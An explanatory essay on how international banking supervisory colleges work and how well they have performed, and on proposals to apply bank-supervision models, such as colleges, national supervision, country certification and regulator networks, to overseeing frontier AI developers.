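# Banking supervisory colleges as a model for overseeing global AI developers

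## How supervisory colleges for banks work

A supervisory college is a standing group of the national authorities that supervise parts of the same international bank. The authority of the bank's home country leads the college, and its members share confidential information about the bank and coordinate their work. Writers on AI governance have looked to bank supervision for ways to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They could borrow three separate arrangements. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, sets common standards for banks. National supervisors closely monitor individual banks in their own countries. Colleges connect the national supervisors of the same bank.

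Supervisory colleges are needed because problems at an international bank can spread from one country to another. Suppose a bank has its parent company in Canada, owns a second bank in Mexico and runs an office in Singapore. The Mexican and Singaporean authorities can each examine the books in their own country. But heavy losses in Mexico can weaken the parent, and a failure in Canada can bring down the businesses abroad. An authority that looks only at its own country may notice the danger too late.

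Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized West German bank that was very active in foreign exchange, failed in 1974. According to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, a page by Citéco, the Paris museum of economics, the failure brought New York's interbank lending market to a standstill and almost caused several other institutions to fail. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of that year. The Committee says that one of its first aims was to make sure that no banking establishment escaped supervision.

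### Home and host, branch and subsidiary

Supervision means continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion to act on it. It is separate from writing the rules. The home supervisor is the authority of the country where the parent firm has its seat, here Canada, and oversees the whole group. Host supervisors are the authorities of the other countries where the bank operates, and each is responsible for the bank's operations in its own country. In consolidated supervision, the home supervisor examines all the group's risks together, wherever the bank has booked them.

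This division of labour goes back to the Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat. The Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983) replaced it after the central bank governors accepted that nobody can judge a bank's soundness without examining its business worldwide.

How much a host supervisor can do depends on the legal form of the local business. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, while a subsidiary is a separate company under local law, wholly or mostly owned by the parent. Under the 1983 text, the home supervisor is mainly responsible for a branch's solvency (whether its assets cover its debts), which depends on the solvency of the whole bank. Home and host supervisors share responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency. The host supervises the subsidiary as a separate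 company with its own capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and the home supervisor assesses whether problems there could hurt the parent.

The host supervisor is initially responsible for overseeing liquidity, the ability to make payments as they fall due, in both branches and subsidiaries, because it usually knows the local money market best. But the parent bank often controls a branch's cash directly, so the home supervisor has to monitor the branch's liquidity too.

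In the example, the Mexican authority can supervise the capital of a Mexican company, but the Singaporean authority has no equivalent company in Singapore. Some hosts require foreign branches to keep a minimum investment in the country, but the Basel Committee did not think this changed who was primarily responsible for solvency. *Branches, Subsidiaries and Foreign Bank Insolvency* (Gatto, 1985) describes how a branch can fail with its parent. On 28 March 1980, Argentina's central bank revoked the licence of Banco de Intercambio Regional and ordered its liquidation. The same day, New York's superintendent of banks took possession of the bank's New York branch. The host had the power to seize the branch, but it was reacting to a decision made in Argentina.

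The 1983 text also covers inadequate supervision. A home supervisor that finds the host's oversight inadequate should extend its own as far as practicable, or discourage the bank from keeping the foreign business. A host that has doubts about the home supervisor should discourage the business or, if it has the power, forbid it. It can also attach conditions. Control over access to the local market therefore gave hosts some leverage long before colleges existed. These were only recommendations. The Committee has no authority above that of states and its decisions have no legal force, as it restated in its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), so each country has to implement the guidance itself.

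### From informal contacts to colleges

For decades, a bank's supervisors dealt with each other through bilateral contacts and loose groups. Basel II, the capital rules the Basel Committee issued in 2004, gave them a stronger reason to meet. Banks could now use their own models to measure more of their risks, and one bank might need supervisors in several countries to approve the same model. Colleges began as a way to coordinate this kind of work, according to a later progress report by the Committee. Many of the older groups became formal colleges only in the years just before the financial crisis of 2007–09.

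The financial crisis led international bodies and political leaders to call for colleges. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum, a body that brought together national financial authorities and international institutions, recommended that each of the largest global financial institutions have a college by the end of the year. The Forum thought that supervisors had communicated fairly well across borders until then, but that a more systematic approach was needed because the turmoil had spread worldwide and exposed difficulties in managing liquidity across borders. In November, two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders extended the call to all major cross-border financial institutions. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) also said that each major global bank should meet regularly with its college to discuss the bank's activities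 and risks.

In 2009 the G20 turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system and coordinates national financial authorities. Under its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), the FSB sets guidelines for supervisory colleges and supports their establishment, and one of its standing committees oversees how they function. The charter creates no legal obligations.

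The detailed guidance came from the Basel Committee, which published good practice principles in October 2010 and promised to review them after about two years. The review led to its *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which was meant to be more realistic about how colleges work. The new version put more weight on contact between meetings. It also dropped a separate eighth principle on risks to the financial system at large, since a college deals with one bank and had never been the main place for coordinating policy on the whole system. The seven remaining principles reappear almost unchanged in the Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), a chapter of the draft consolidated guidelines it put out for comment in February 2026.

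### Purpose and membership

Under the first principle, the purpose of a college is to help its members better understand the risks and weak points of the whole banking group. Supervisors share what they know about their own parts of the group, and each uses the combined picture, which it could not have put together alone, in its own supervision. The Basel Committee defines a college as a set of ongoing relationships, so a phone call or letter between two members counts as college business just as a formal meeting does.

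The home supervisor decides the college's structure, which is the subject of the second principle. It bases the structure on the bank's international operations, after discussion with hosts and, where appropriate, the bank, and it chooses which hosts to include. The Basel Committee lists two kinds of consideration: how much the local business matters to the group, and how much the bank matters to the host country. The local business may matter to the group because, for instance, it holds a large share of the group's risk-weighted assets or manages risk for a whole region. The bank's importance to the host country depends on factors such as its market share and whether the host has classed the local business as a domestic systemically important bank, one whose failure would damage that country's economy.

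A subsidiary may be a very small part of its banking group and still be one of the largest banks in a small country. Its host supervisor then has a great deal at stake but little claim on the home supervisor's attention. The 2014 revision gave such hosts a better argument for joining the college, but the home supervisor still decides who joins. A host that it leaves out can ask why, and the home supervisor should consider other ways of keeping that host informed, such as bilateral contacts or workshops.

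The Committee observes that members may share information less effectively as a college grows, which is a reason to keep some hosts out. A common solution is to have two layers. The core college consists of the few supervisors responsible for the parts of the group that take the main risks, and may have only two members. The universal college includes more hosts, though not necessarily all, and its members receive less detailed information. Home supervisors can also form subgroups for a region, a business line or a type of risk, and can invite insurance or securities supervisors when the bank has large operations in those fields.

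The home supervisor also does the college's clerical work. It circulates agendas and papers, keeps contact lists up to date, records action points and follows up on them. It should tell the hosts and the bank who belongs to the college. Hosts have to send people who are senior enough and know the bank.

### Sharing information

Information is the main thing that passes through a college. Under the third principle, members should promptly share what they know about the group's principal risks and how the bank manages them. Typical material includes:

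- supervisors' own risk assessments and the significant findings of their reviews
- the bank's capital and liquidity position and its strategic plans
- enforcement action that may significantly affect the group
- assessments of the bank's governance, risk culture and controls against money laundering
- highlights of audit reports and plans for a crisis

The home supervisor decides what information each layer of the college receives. Capital and liquidity plans may stay within the core college, while general risk profiles go to every member. But if the core college reaches a conclusion that affects a host outside it, the home supervisor should tell that host in good time. The Committee found in surveys in 2011 and 2012 that at least one home supervisor went further by sending hosts a quarterly newsletter on the bank's strategy, finances and recent audits.

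Because information about a bank can be confidential, supervisors usually share it across borders under a written statement of cooperation, often a memorandum of understanding between two authorities. The Basel Committee set out what such a statement should contain. When a bank applies to open or buy a foreign business, the host supervisor notifies the home supervisor, which on request reports whether the bank substantially complies with the law at home and seems able to manage the new business. Once the business is running, each supervisor tells the other about material problems and, if possible, gives notice before taking formal enforcement action. The home supervisor can also inspect the business on site. It first reads the host's reports and tells the host what it plans to examine, and the host should then let it in, alone or with host staff.

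Much of the rest is about confidentiality. An authority that receives information may use it only for lawful supervisory purposes. It should get the supplying authority's agreement before passing the information to anyone else, and the supplying authority can attach conditions. If a court or a law compels disclosure, the recipient has to warn the supplying authority promptly and protect the information as far as the law allows.

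Before signing, a supervisor should check that there is enough cross-border business to justify the arrangement and that the other country protects confidential information by equivalent legal rules. It should also judge whether the other authority is reliable in practice, for which the Committee mentions judicial and political credibility as well as regulatory track record. A supervisor may therefore have good reason to withhold information from a country whose laws look adequate.

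A statement of cooperation is not necessarily legally binding. The Committee calls it "a promise of intent", and it cannot override national secrecy or privacy laws. The Committee also warns against drafting one too tightly, because supervisors may then be less able to communicate. The lack of a statement should not stop members from sharing whatever the law permits.

The fourth of the seven principles covers communication channels. The home supervisor provides secure means of contact, often a protected website that holds the college's documents, and the hosts should use them regularly. Hosts also have to report any confidentiality rules that limit which channels they can use. For the largest banks, the core college should meet at least once a year, in person or, under the 2026 draft, in hybrid form. Between meetings, members use video and audio calls, which also help hosts that cannot afford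 to travel.

### Working together and dealing with the bank

Under the fifth principle, members can also carry out supervisory work jointly, usually a risk assessment of the whole group. The home supervisor sets a timetable, and each host assesses the local business. In the example, the Mexican authority would report on the loans, capital and management of the Mexican bank, and the Canadian authority would take that into account in its assessment of the group. The Canadian authority also shares information with the Mexican authority, because the Mexican bank may depend on decisions and systems in Canada that its own supervisor cannot easily see. The members discuss the results together with stress tests, which estimate how the bank would fare in a deep recession, for example. They should then either be satisfied that the bank manages its risks adequately or know where it does not.

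When a bank needs approval for its internal risk models, home and host supervisors divide the review so that they do not repeat each other's checks. The home supervisor may draft an assessment for the college to discuss, and members track whether the bank still meets the requirements. Some supervisors have inspected a bank's models together on site. Joint work happens only by agreement, and a supervisor that lets a foreign supervisor do some of the checks remains fully responsible for its own decisions.

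A bank's supervisors can each ask for the same information in a different way, so the sixth principle makes the home supervisor responsible for coordinating the college's requests. The home supervisor deals with the parent company and the host supervisors deal with the local businesses, but the members agree beforehand on what feedback to give so that the bank receives consistent messages. The bank's managers may attend some college meetings to present its strategy and outlook. Each supervisor also continues its ordinary contact with its part of the bank.

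A host supervisor may also need information about the rest of the group. If it cannot get this from local managers, it asks the home supervisor, which should try to promptly supply what it considers relevant and proportionate, within legal limits. For a host without a subsidiary or much market power, this may be the only way to learn what is happening at the parent.

### Preparing for a crisis

The seventh principle distinguishes between supervising a bank that is in business and handling one that may be about to fail. The largest banks have a separate crisis management group for the second task, made up of supervisors and other relevant authorities. The group works on recovery plans, which set out how the bank would return to financial health after heavy losses, and resolution plans, which set out how the authorities would deal with its failure while keeping essential services going. It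 normally leads on resolution plans. Responsibility for recovery plans varies by country and sometimes lies with the college.

The college contributes mostly before a crisis, by preparing an up-to-date chart of the group's legal entities, emergency funding plans and a contact list. The home supervisor should tell host supervisors that belong to the college but not to the crisis management group how planning is going and, as far as possible, what the main elements of the plans are. If a bank has no crisis management group, the college writes a crisis preparedness plan that sets out who would do what, including central banks, finance ministries and deposit insurers.

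The Basel Committee acknowledges that it is "not necessarily clear" when responsibility should move from the college to the crisis management group, and leaves the decision to the home supervisor. A host supervisor outside the crisis group could therefore lose its regular source of information just when it needs it most. The Committee also recognises that the law may prevent the home supervisor from sharing information in a crisis.

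### Who decides, and the exception in the EU

Colleges can inform decisions but generally do not make them. The authority that makes a decision acts under its own country's law, and the Committee states explicitly that a college is no substitute for effective national supervision. If the Canadian and Mexican authorities disagree about how much capital the Mexican subsidiary needs, they can argue about it in the college, but the college cannot settle the matter by vote. The Mexican authority can still use its powers over the subsidiary.

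The European Union has gone further, with a framework for cooperation that legally binds supervisors throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). College members there must work towards joint decisions on the capital and liquidity requirements set for the individual bank on top of the minimum rules for all banks. They prepare for these decisions by jointly assessing the group's risks.

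Article 113 of the EU's 2013 banking directive (2013/36/EU) governs what happens when a bank's home and host supervisors cannot agree. For capital, they have four months to reach a decision after the home supervisor circulates its risk assessment. During that time, any of them can trigger a consultation with the European Banking Authority, the EU's agency for banking rules. If they still disagree at the deadline, the home supervisor sets the requirement for the group as a whole and each host sets the one for its own subsidiary, after considering the others' views. An authority can prevent this split by formally referring the dispute to the European Banking Authority before the deadline. The supervisors must then wait for the agency and make their decisions conform to any ruling it issues.

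Supervisors from outside the European Economic Area can take part in an EU college if all the EU authorities in it agree that those supervisors' confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's. They may contribute to the risk assessment and to the discussion of capital and liquidity, but the joint decision does not bind them.

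## How well colleges have worked

Colleges spread quickly after the financial crisis. In its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015), the Basel Committee listed 68 banking groups in 20 countries that had a college at the end of March 2015. They included all the global systemically important banks, the ones whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system, except two that had very little business abroad. By June 2017 the number of groups had fallen to 65, according to a second report with the same title (2017).

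It is much harder to tell whether colleges make banks safer. Most of the direct evidence comes from the supervisors who run and attend the colleges.

### The supervisors' own reviews

For the 2015 report, the Committee's working group on colleges heard 13 case studies from members in the Americas, Europe and Asia. Home supervisors presented most of them, and other members added their experience as hosts. The aim was to compare practices, and the Committee said it was not evaluating individual colleges. It had tried questionnaires in 2011 and 2012, but colleges differed so much that the answers were hard to interpret. For the 2017 report it returned to surveys, on three topics that had caused trouble: sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for a crisis.

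Both reports describe progress. Supervisors shared more information, which hosts said helped them understand the whole group better. In one case study, a home supervisor admitted that it had once given its wider college mostly public information, despite confidentiality agreements. It began to share more useful material after the hosts told it that this added very little. In at least one other case, supervisors from three countries jointly reviewed the operations of a large global bank.

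The remaining problems, some of them legal, were much the same in both reports. Secrecy laws blocked some exchanges of information, and supervisors sometimes held back because they were unsure what the law allowed. The agreements meant to solve this are not enforceable, and the 2015 review mentions rare cases in which supervisors did not honour them.

Staff were also scarce. Some host supervisors turned down invitations because attending took too much time and money. Most home supervisors that ran both a college and a crisis management group named a lack of resources as a key obstacle.

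Home and host supervisors also expected different things. In the 2017 survey, home supervisors were more positive than hosts about how much information they shared and how well colleges prepared for a crisis. Hosts were unsure how much their contributions influenced the group's risk assessment. But most hosts rated their own part in crisis discussions as "limited contribution" or "no contribution".

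The Committee chose to collect feedback from supervisors, who were reviewing their own work, rather than from banks or other outsiders. It also did not compare banks that had colleges with similar banks that did not. A supervisor can truthfully report that a meeting was informative without knowing whether it made the bank any safer. The supervisors' complaints are probably more reliable than their praise, since they had little to gain from complaining.

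The European Banking Authority (EBA) is a slightly more distant observer, although national supervisors vote on its board. In 2025 it closely followed six EU colleges, chosen partly for variety and partly because it saw room for improvement, and its staff attended nine meetings. In *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), the EBA rated cooperation as good overall and found that supervisors discussed early warning signs such as falling asset quality. But the home supervisor sometimes did most of the sharing and questioning, and papers sometimes arrived shortly before the meeting. Discussions mostly covered the banking group one company at a time. In some colleges, members settled parts of their joint decisions on capital and liquidity mainly in writing and hardly discussed the figures when they met. Hosts can therefore remain fairly passive even where the law requires supervisors to work towards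 joint decisions.

The EU also has separate colleges for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism (AML/CFT), which bring together the supervisors of financial firms that operate in at least three member states. The EBA has monitored these colleges since 2020, most recently in its *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025). According to the EBA's announcement of the report (2025), they similarly exchange information effectively but have yet to coordinate their response to problems that affect several parts of a group.

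### Why supervisors withhold information or act late

More staff and clearer laws would not remove every obstacle, because home and host supervisors are each responsible for financial stability in their own country and so have different interests. If a home supervisor reveals weakness at the parent bank, hosts may ring-fence the local businesses, which means stopping them from sending money to the rest of the group. That could weaken the parent further. A host may keep quiet about a troubled subsidiary for fear that the parent will withdraw its support.

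In the World Bank paper *Cross border banking supervision*, D'Hulster (2011) mapped these conflicts between home and host supervisors. She concluded that they escalate as a bank's health worsens, and that cooperation breaks down if the countries have not agreed beforehand how to handle a failure and divide its costs. Promoting good practice in colleges is therefore not enough. Her analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but the collapse of Fortis in 2008 fits it well. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had already argued over who should lead the bank's supervision. The governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first tried to rescue it together, but when that failed to calm the markets, each dealt with its own part.

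The stakes for home and host supervisors are especially unequal when the host country is small. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there was only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet (Beck 2025). The Vienna Initiative, a forum of banks, authorities and international institutions concerned with emerging Europe, has warned that a college formed around one bank may overlook effects on other banks and countries.

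An example with illustrative figures shows why sharing information may not be enough. Suppose a bank's failure would cost its home country 30 and other countries 70, and the home country could prevent it by spending 50. The countries as a group would benefit, because spending 50 would avoid a loss of 100. But the home country would be spending 50 to avoid a loss of only 30, so it does better by letting the bank fail.

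Suppose the supervisors form a college and tell each other everything they know. The home supervisor learns that the other countries would lose 70, but its own country would still pay 50 to save 30, so the home country has no financial reason to act. The decision could change if the supervisor learned that the home country had underestimated its own loss, for instance if the true figure were 60. Hosts could also use the information to protect themselves if they had legal power over the local business.

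Compensation can change this. If the host countries contribute 30, the home country spends 20 to avoid a loss of 30, and the hosts spend 30 to avoid a loss of 70. Any contribution between 20 and 70 leaves both sides better off. A binding joint decision can also work if whoever makes it counts the losses in every country. But if the home country had to pay the whole bill, it would end up 20 worse off than if it had allowed the failure, so it has little reason to accept such an arrangement without some agreement on costs.

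Economists have long disagreed about how far countries should go in sharing bank supervision. Schüler (2003), in *Incentive Problems in Banking Supervision*, argued that a single European supervisor would take cross-border effects into account. Because he thought this politically difficult, he recommended explicit agreements with penalties for breaking them. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, argued that a common supervisor is more worthwhile when bank failures do more harm across borders. They found it less worthwhile when the costs of failure differ between countries, because a single policy may then suit none of them. The Basel Committee thought it "probably unrealistic" to expect joint decisions on capital and liquidity outside the EU, between countries without a common legal framework.

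### Evidence on when regulators step in

Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, tested whether national interests affect how long regulators wait. In their model, a bank has invested 1, and its supervisor learns the probability λ that the investment will succeed and return R. If the supervisor closes the bank immediately, it recovers the 1. If it lets the bank continue and the investment fails, the money is gone and the economy suffers further damage c. A supervisor that cared about everyone affected would close the bank when

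λR − (1 − λ)c < 1

The left side is the expected value of continuing, and the right side is the value of closing now. For a bank funded 90% by debt, with R at 1.085 and c at 0.5, the supervisor should step in once the chance of failure exceeds about 5.4%.

A national supervisor counts only the gains and losses in its own country. If half of a bank's deposits belong to foreigners, the supervisor waits to intervene until the chance of failure reaches about 7.5%. If half the assets are abroad, so that half the wider damage falls there, it waits until 6.4%. Foreign ownership has the opposite effect, because shareholders gain most when a weak bank continues and recovers. If half of them are foreign, the supervisor intervenes at only 2.8%. When the foreign proportions of deposits, assets and ownership are equal, these biases cancel out.

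The economists then examined regulators' interventions, including bailouts, in 55 banks across 15 countries between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's weakness by the price of insuring its debt against default three days before the intervention. A higher price suggested that the regulator had waited longer. After allowing for factors such as the bank's size and state ownership, the price was 0.84 to 0.98% lower for each extra percentage point of foreign ownership, and 0.78 to 1.3% higher for each extra point of foreign assets or deposits.

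The result held when Beck and colleagues added 40 banks in which regulators had not intervened, to check whether their choice of banks had skewed it. The sample is still small and comes from one unusual crisis. The simple correlations were not statistically significant, and the pattern appeared only after they controlled for other differences between the banks. Their study supports the view that national interests delay action, but they did not test whether belonging to a college reduces the delay.

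Other studies come closer to that question, though they examine cooperation agreements in general. Beck summarises work with two co-authors, based on data from 93 countries between 1995 and 2013, which found that more cooperation between supervisors went with greater stability, but only at smaller cross-border banks. The largest may be too complex to supervise well, or may move their risks elsewhere. In later work on banking groups from 47 home countries, the same team found that when a home supervisor cooperated more with supervisors in some host countries, the group's subsidiaries in other host countries lent more and became riskier. This effect was weaker where the subsidiary's own supervisor was strict or took part in the cooperation. A college that leaves out some host countries could therefore push risk towards them.

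### The Icelandic banks in 2008

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008. In the study of 55 banks, they and the American bank Washington Mutual were the most expensive to insure when regulators intervened. Beck and colleagues think Iceland's late intervention fits their model, because the banks had many foreign assets and depositors but were almost entirely domestically owned.

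Much of the foreign money came in through branches, which left host supervisors with little information and even less power. Landsbanki, one of the three Icelandic banks, collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches called Icesave. Another, Kaupthing, owned a separate British bank, which the British authorities could put into administration. Icesave had no British company for them to take over, and the British government resorted to an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in the country.

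The hosts also lacked the usual option of refusing entry to a doubtful bank. Under European single market rules, which Iceland followed, a bank licensed in one country could open branches in the others if it met common minimum standards. The countries had also not agreed who would pay if such a bank failed. Britain and the Netherlands compensated savers and then sought repayment from Iceland, until a European court ruled in Iceland's favour in 2013.

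Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission, which concluded in its 2010 report that the authorities would have had to act by 2006 to have a chance of preventing the banks' collapse without serious losses on their assets. By 2008 the banks were several times the size of Iceland's economy, and no college could have given Iceland the money to rescue them or given British or Dutch supervisors control over Landsbanki's solvency.

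The collapse is not a fair test of modern colleges, because the Basel Committee published its first principles for them two years later. A well-run college might have alerted the host supervisors earlier, who might then have warned savers or pressed Landsbanki to move its deposits into a subsidiary. But no one can know whether Iceland's supervisor would have shared bad news that could have started a run on the bank.

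### Credit Suisse in 2023

Credit Suisse is a better test. It was on the Basel Committee's lists of banks with colleges in 2015 and 2017, and its crisis management group had spent years preparing for its possible failure. The plan was to make shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses while the bank stayed open. In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn large sums, the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse. They supported the deal with central bank loans and state guarantees, and the government used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote.

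In *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the FSB found that the international framework had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the takeover, although they preferred the takeover. But it found unresolved legal problems in imposing losses on bondholders across borders, and it called for more communication with authorities outside the core of the crisis management group. Hosts in the outer circle had made a similar complaint to the Basel Committee eight years earlier.

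Cross-border preparation therefore gave Switzerland more options, but the Swiss authorities made the decision under Swiss law. They also had strong reasons to act, since the collapse of one of the country's two largest banks would have done great damage at home. The case provides little evidence of how authorities would act when most of the damage would fall abroad, as in the example above.

There is also no sign that better information from hosts would have saved the bank. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, reviewed its own work later in 2023 and concluded that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It asked for stronger powers, including the power to impose fines, which a college could not have given it. The college may have helped supervisors spot problems sooner or kept the bank's foreign businesses calmer during the rescue, but outsiders cannot tell because its discussions are confidential.

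## Proposals to borrow from bank supervision for AI, and what already exists

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an AI college, a supervisory college formed around one frontier AI developer. Such a design would settle which authority would lead the college, which others would join and what the developer would have to tell them. Most writers who point to banking want either a common forum like the Basel Committee or close national supervision of each developer. Some of their suggestions closely resemble a college, though they don't use the word.

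### A common forum like the Basel Committee

Pablo Hernández de Cos made an early version of the argument in January 2024, when he was chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain. He said countries were less likely to find the right answer to AI if they did not coordinate (Prakash 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). Financial regulators had kept working together while cooperation in other fields faltered, he said, and AI policy could draw on that experience to some extent. His argument extended beyond banking because he expected AI to have more important effects than those on financial stability.

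These remarks, made in a newspaper interview, did not specify who would belong to such a forum or what it would decide. The Basel Committee's members already supervised banks when they began to meet, but in early 2024 few countries had an authority with legal powers over frontier AI developers, so an AI forum would have had few obvious members.

*How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) starts from the use of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake nude images. Online safety regulators in several countries had powers to act against xAI, but they seem to have coordinated little in practice and apparently shared no confidential findings during the crisis. Bennett, who used to lead international online safety work at the British communications regulator Ofcom, thinks a regulator acting alone is a poor match for a company with xAI's wealth and political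 friends.

His remedy would let countries keep different laws, and they will go on banning different kinds of content. But many of these laws require companies to assess risks, undergo audits and answer requests for information. Regulators could agree on when a company should assess its risks, how to judge the assessment and what to demand if it falls short. A company's compliance or failure in one country would then count for more in the others.

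Bennett also wants regulators to share information about the companies they jointly oversee and to coordinate enforcement. He recognises that the Basel Committee only sets common standards and expectations, but he does not mention that banking has supervisory colleges for these other tasks. He expects the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, an informal forum, to take them on eventually. He cites data protection and competition authorities as encouragement, because they share intelligence despite similar secrecy rules.

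He does not say which regulator would lead on a given company, or what would happen if two disagreed. His proposal also concerns online safety, and a regulator with power over the images a chatbot produces may have none over a dangerous ability the developer discovers before releasing a model.

### Close national supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes overseeing AI developers the way officials oversee individual banks. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level and look at new products before they reach the market. They can order changes when something worries them. Wills thinks this approach suits AI because governments do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules. Supervisors can build expertise first and intervene more firmly if serious risks appear.

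Under his design, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about new capabilities and the developer's own use of AI before the public did, which would not happen under rules that apply only when a product goes on sale.

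The main drawback is the discretion this gives officials. They might act arbitrarily, hold back useful products or become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore accepts supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

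Wills believes frontier AI meets this test. The claim that nothing else would work is the most open to dispute, since other options include fixed safety rules and making developers pay for harm. He replies that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that lawsuits are poorly suited to society-wide risks. That is a stronger argument against relying on either one alone than against combining them.

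Wills's post discusses how a government would supervise the developers under its authority, but not how it would deal with foreign supervisors. A ban on unsupervised training gives power mainly to the country where the training happens. A country whose people only use the model would need another way to influence the developer, such as setting conditions on selling the model there. National supervision would still help lay the groundwork for a supervisory college, because members can share only what they have found out.

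### Linking regulators that already exist

A more modest approach relies on existing authorities. Countries are unlikely to agree on a single AI law soon, but their financial supervisors, data protection authorities and competition agencies already have to deal with AI, and few have enough experts. These agencies could pool their knowledge within each country and then work with counterparts in countries that have similar laws.

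Some cooperation between regulators has already begun. In the UK, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and financial conduct. In June 2023 it launched an international network with similar groups from other countries, including Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands. At the network's second meeting, in January 2024, members discussed AI and how to share information.

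Unlike a supervisory college, such a network is organised around subjects rather than a single firm. British and Irish officials could compare their approaches to chatbots without seeing each other's files on a particular developer. To form a college, they would need a lead authority and a legal way to share the company's confidential information. They might also need new members, because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is outside the usual work of competition and data protection agencies.

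### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international body that would check countries instead of companies. Their plan has four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to the developers there.
3. An International AI Organization examines whether the country's oversight is good enough and, if so, certifies the country.
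4. Participating states ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. International sanctions usually fail because states have to act together to impose them. This condition would give each state its own reason to impose the bans, and states would have to coordinate to avoid doing so.

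Suppose a developer is based in country A and people in country B use its models. In a college, A's authority would tell B's authority what it had found at the developer. Under certification, B would rely on A's certificate without needing to see anything from inside the company, and would shut out products that depend on A's AI if A lost the certificate. An international body would decide for every country whether A's supervision could be trusted, whereas the Basel Committee's 1983 advice left that decision to each host supervisor.

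The plan protects sensitive technology, because developers would deal mainly with regulators in their own country. It could also help poorer states, which could ask the organisation to monitor firms on their behalf. But country B would learn from a certificate only that country A has an adequate system, not that A's regulator found a flaw last week in a model B's hospitals use. If A is home to the leading developers, penalising it with a ban would deprive B of their products. A small group of countries might not dare to impose one, and Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme may have to start with a small group.

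### A new institution or a network

On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a call for control of frontier AI, led by Finland and Norway. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it with the European Commission. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before a model's release, with outside experts having enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states would consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

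This body would do much more than a college, which neither writes nor enforces standards. It is unclear from these three tasks whether it would inspect developers itself or, as in the certification plan, check the work of national regulators. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India. The signatories were therefore mostly in the position of host countries, asking for influence over companies based elsewhere. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

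Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, counted more than 30 signatory countries three weeks later. He supports the call for testing but doubts the need for a new institution. He thinks the more pressing problem is that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He proposes building expertise in many countries and then connecting it.

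Komaitis takes internet security as his model. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. Different networks and countries then formed teams to handle such incidents, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them without putting them under a central authority. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop the same way, with tests that others can reproduce, accreditation for institutes that handle sensitive systems, and controlled access to models. This would also bring in local knowledge, since a researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

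Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this weakens the comparison. A security team can study an attack on its own network without anyone's permission, but an AI institute can study an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or is legally required to allow it.

### Who can compel a developer to cooperate

The most likely members of an AI college differ sharply in their legal powers. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual global revenue, whichever is higher, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown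 as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026). The rules cover American companies that offer their models in the EU.

The British government set up its AI Security Institute inside a ministry, without statutory powers, and the institute tests models that developers agree to provide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also worked through voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. This was much like the work of a core college, because two national authorities examined the same firm's product, but either company could have refused.

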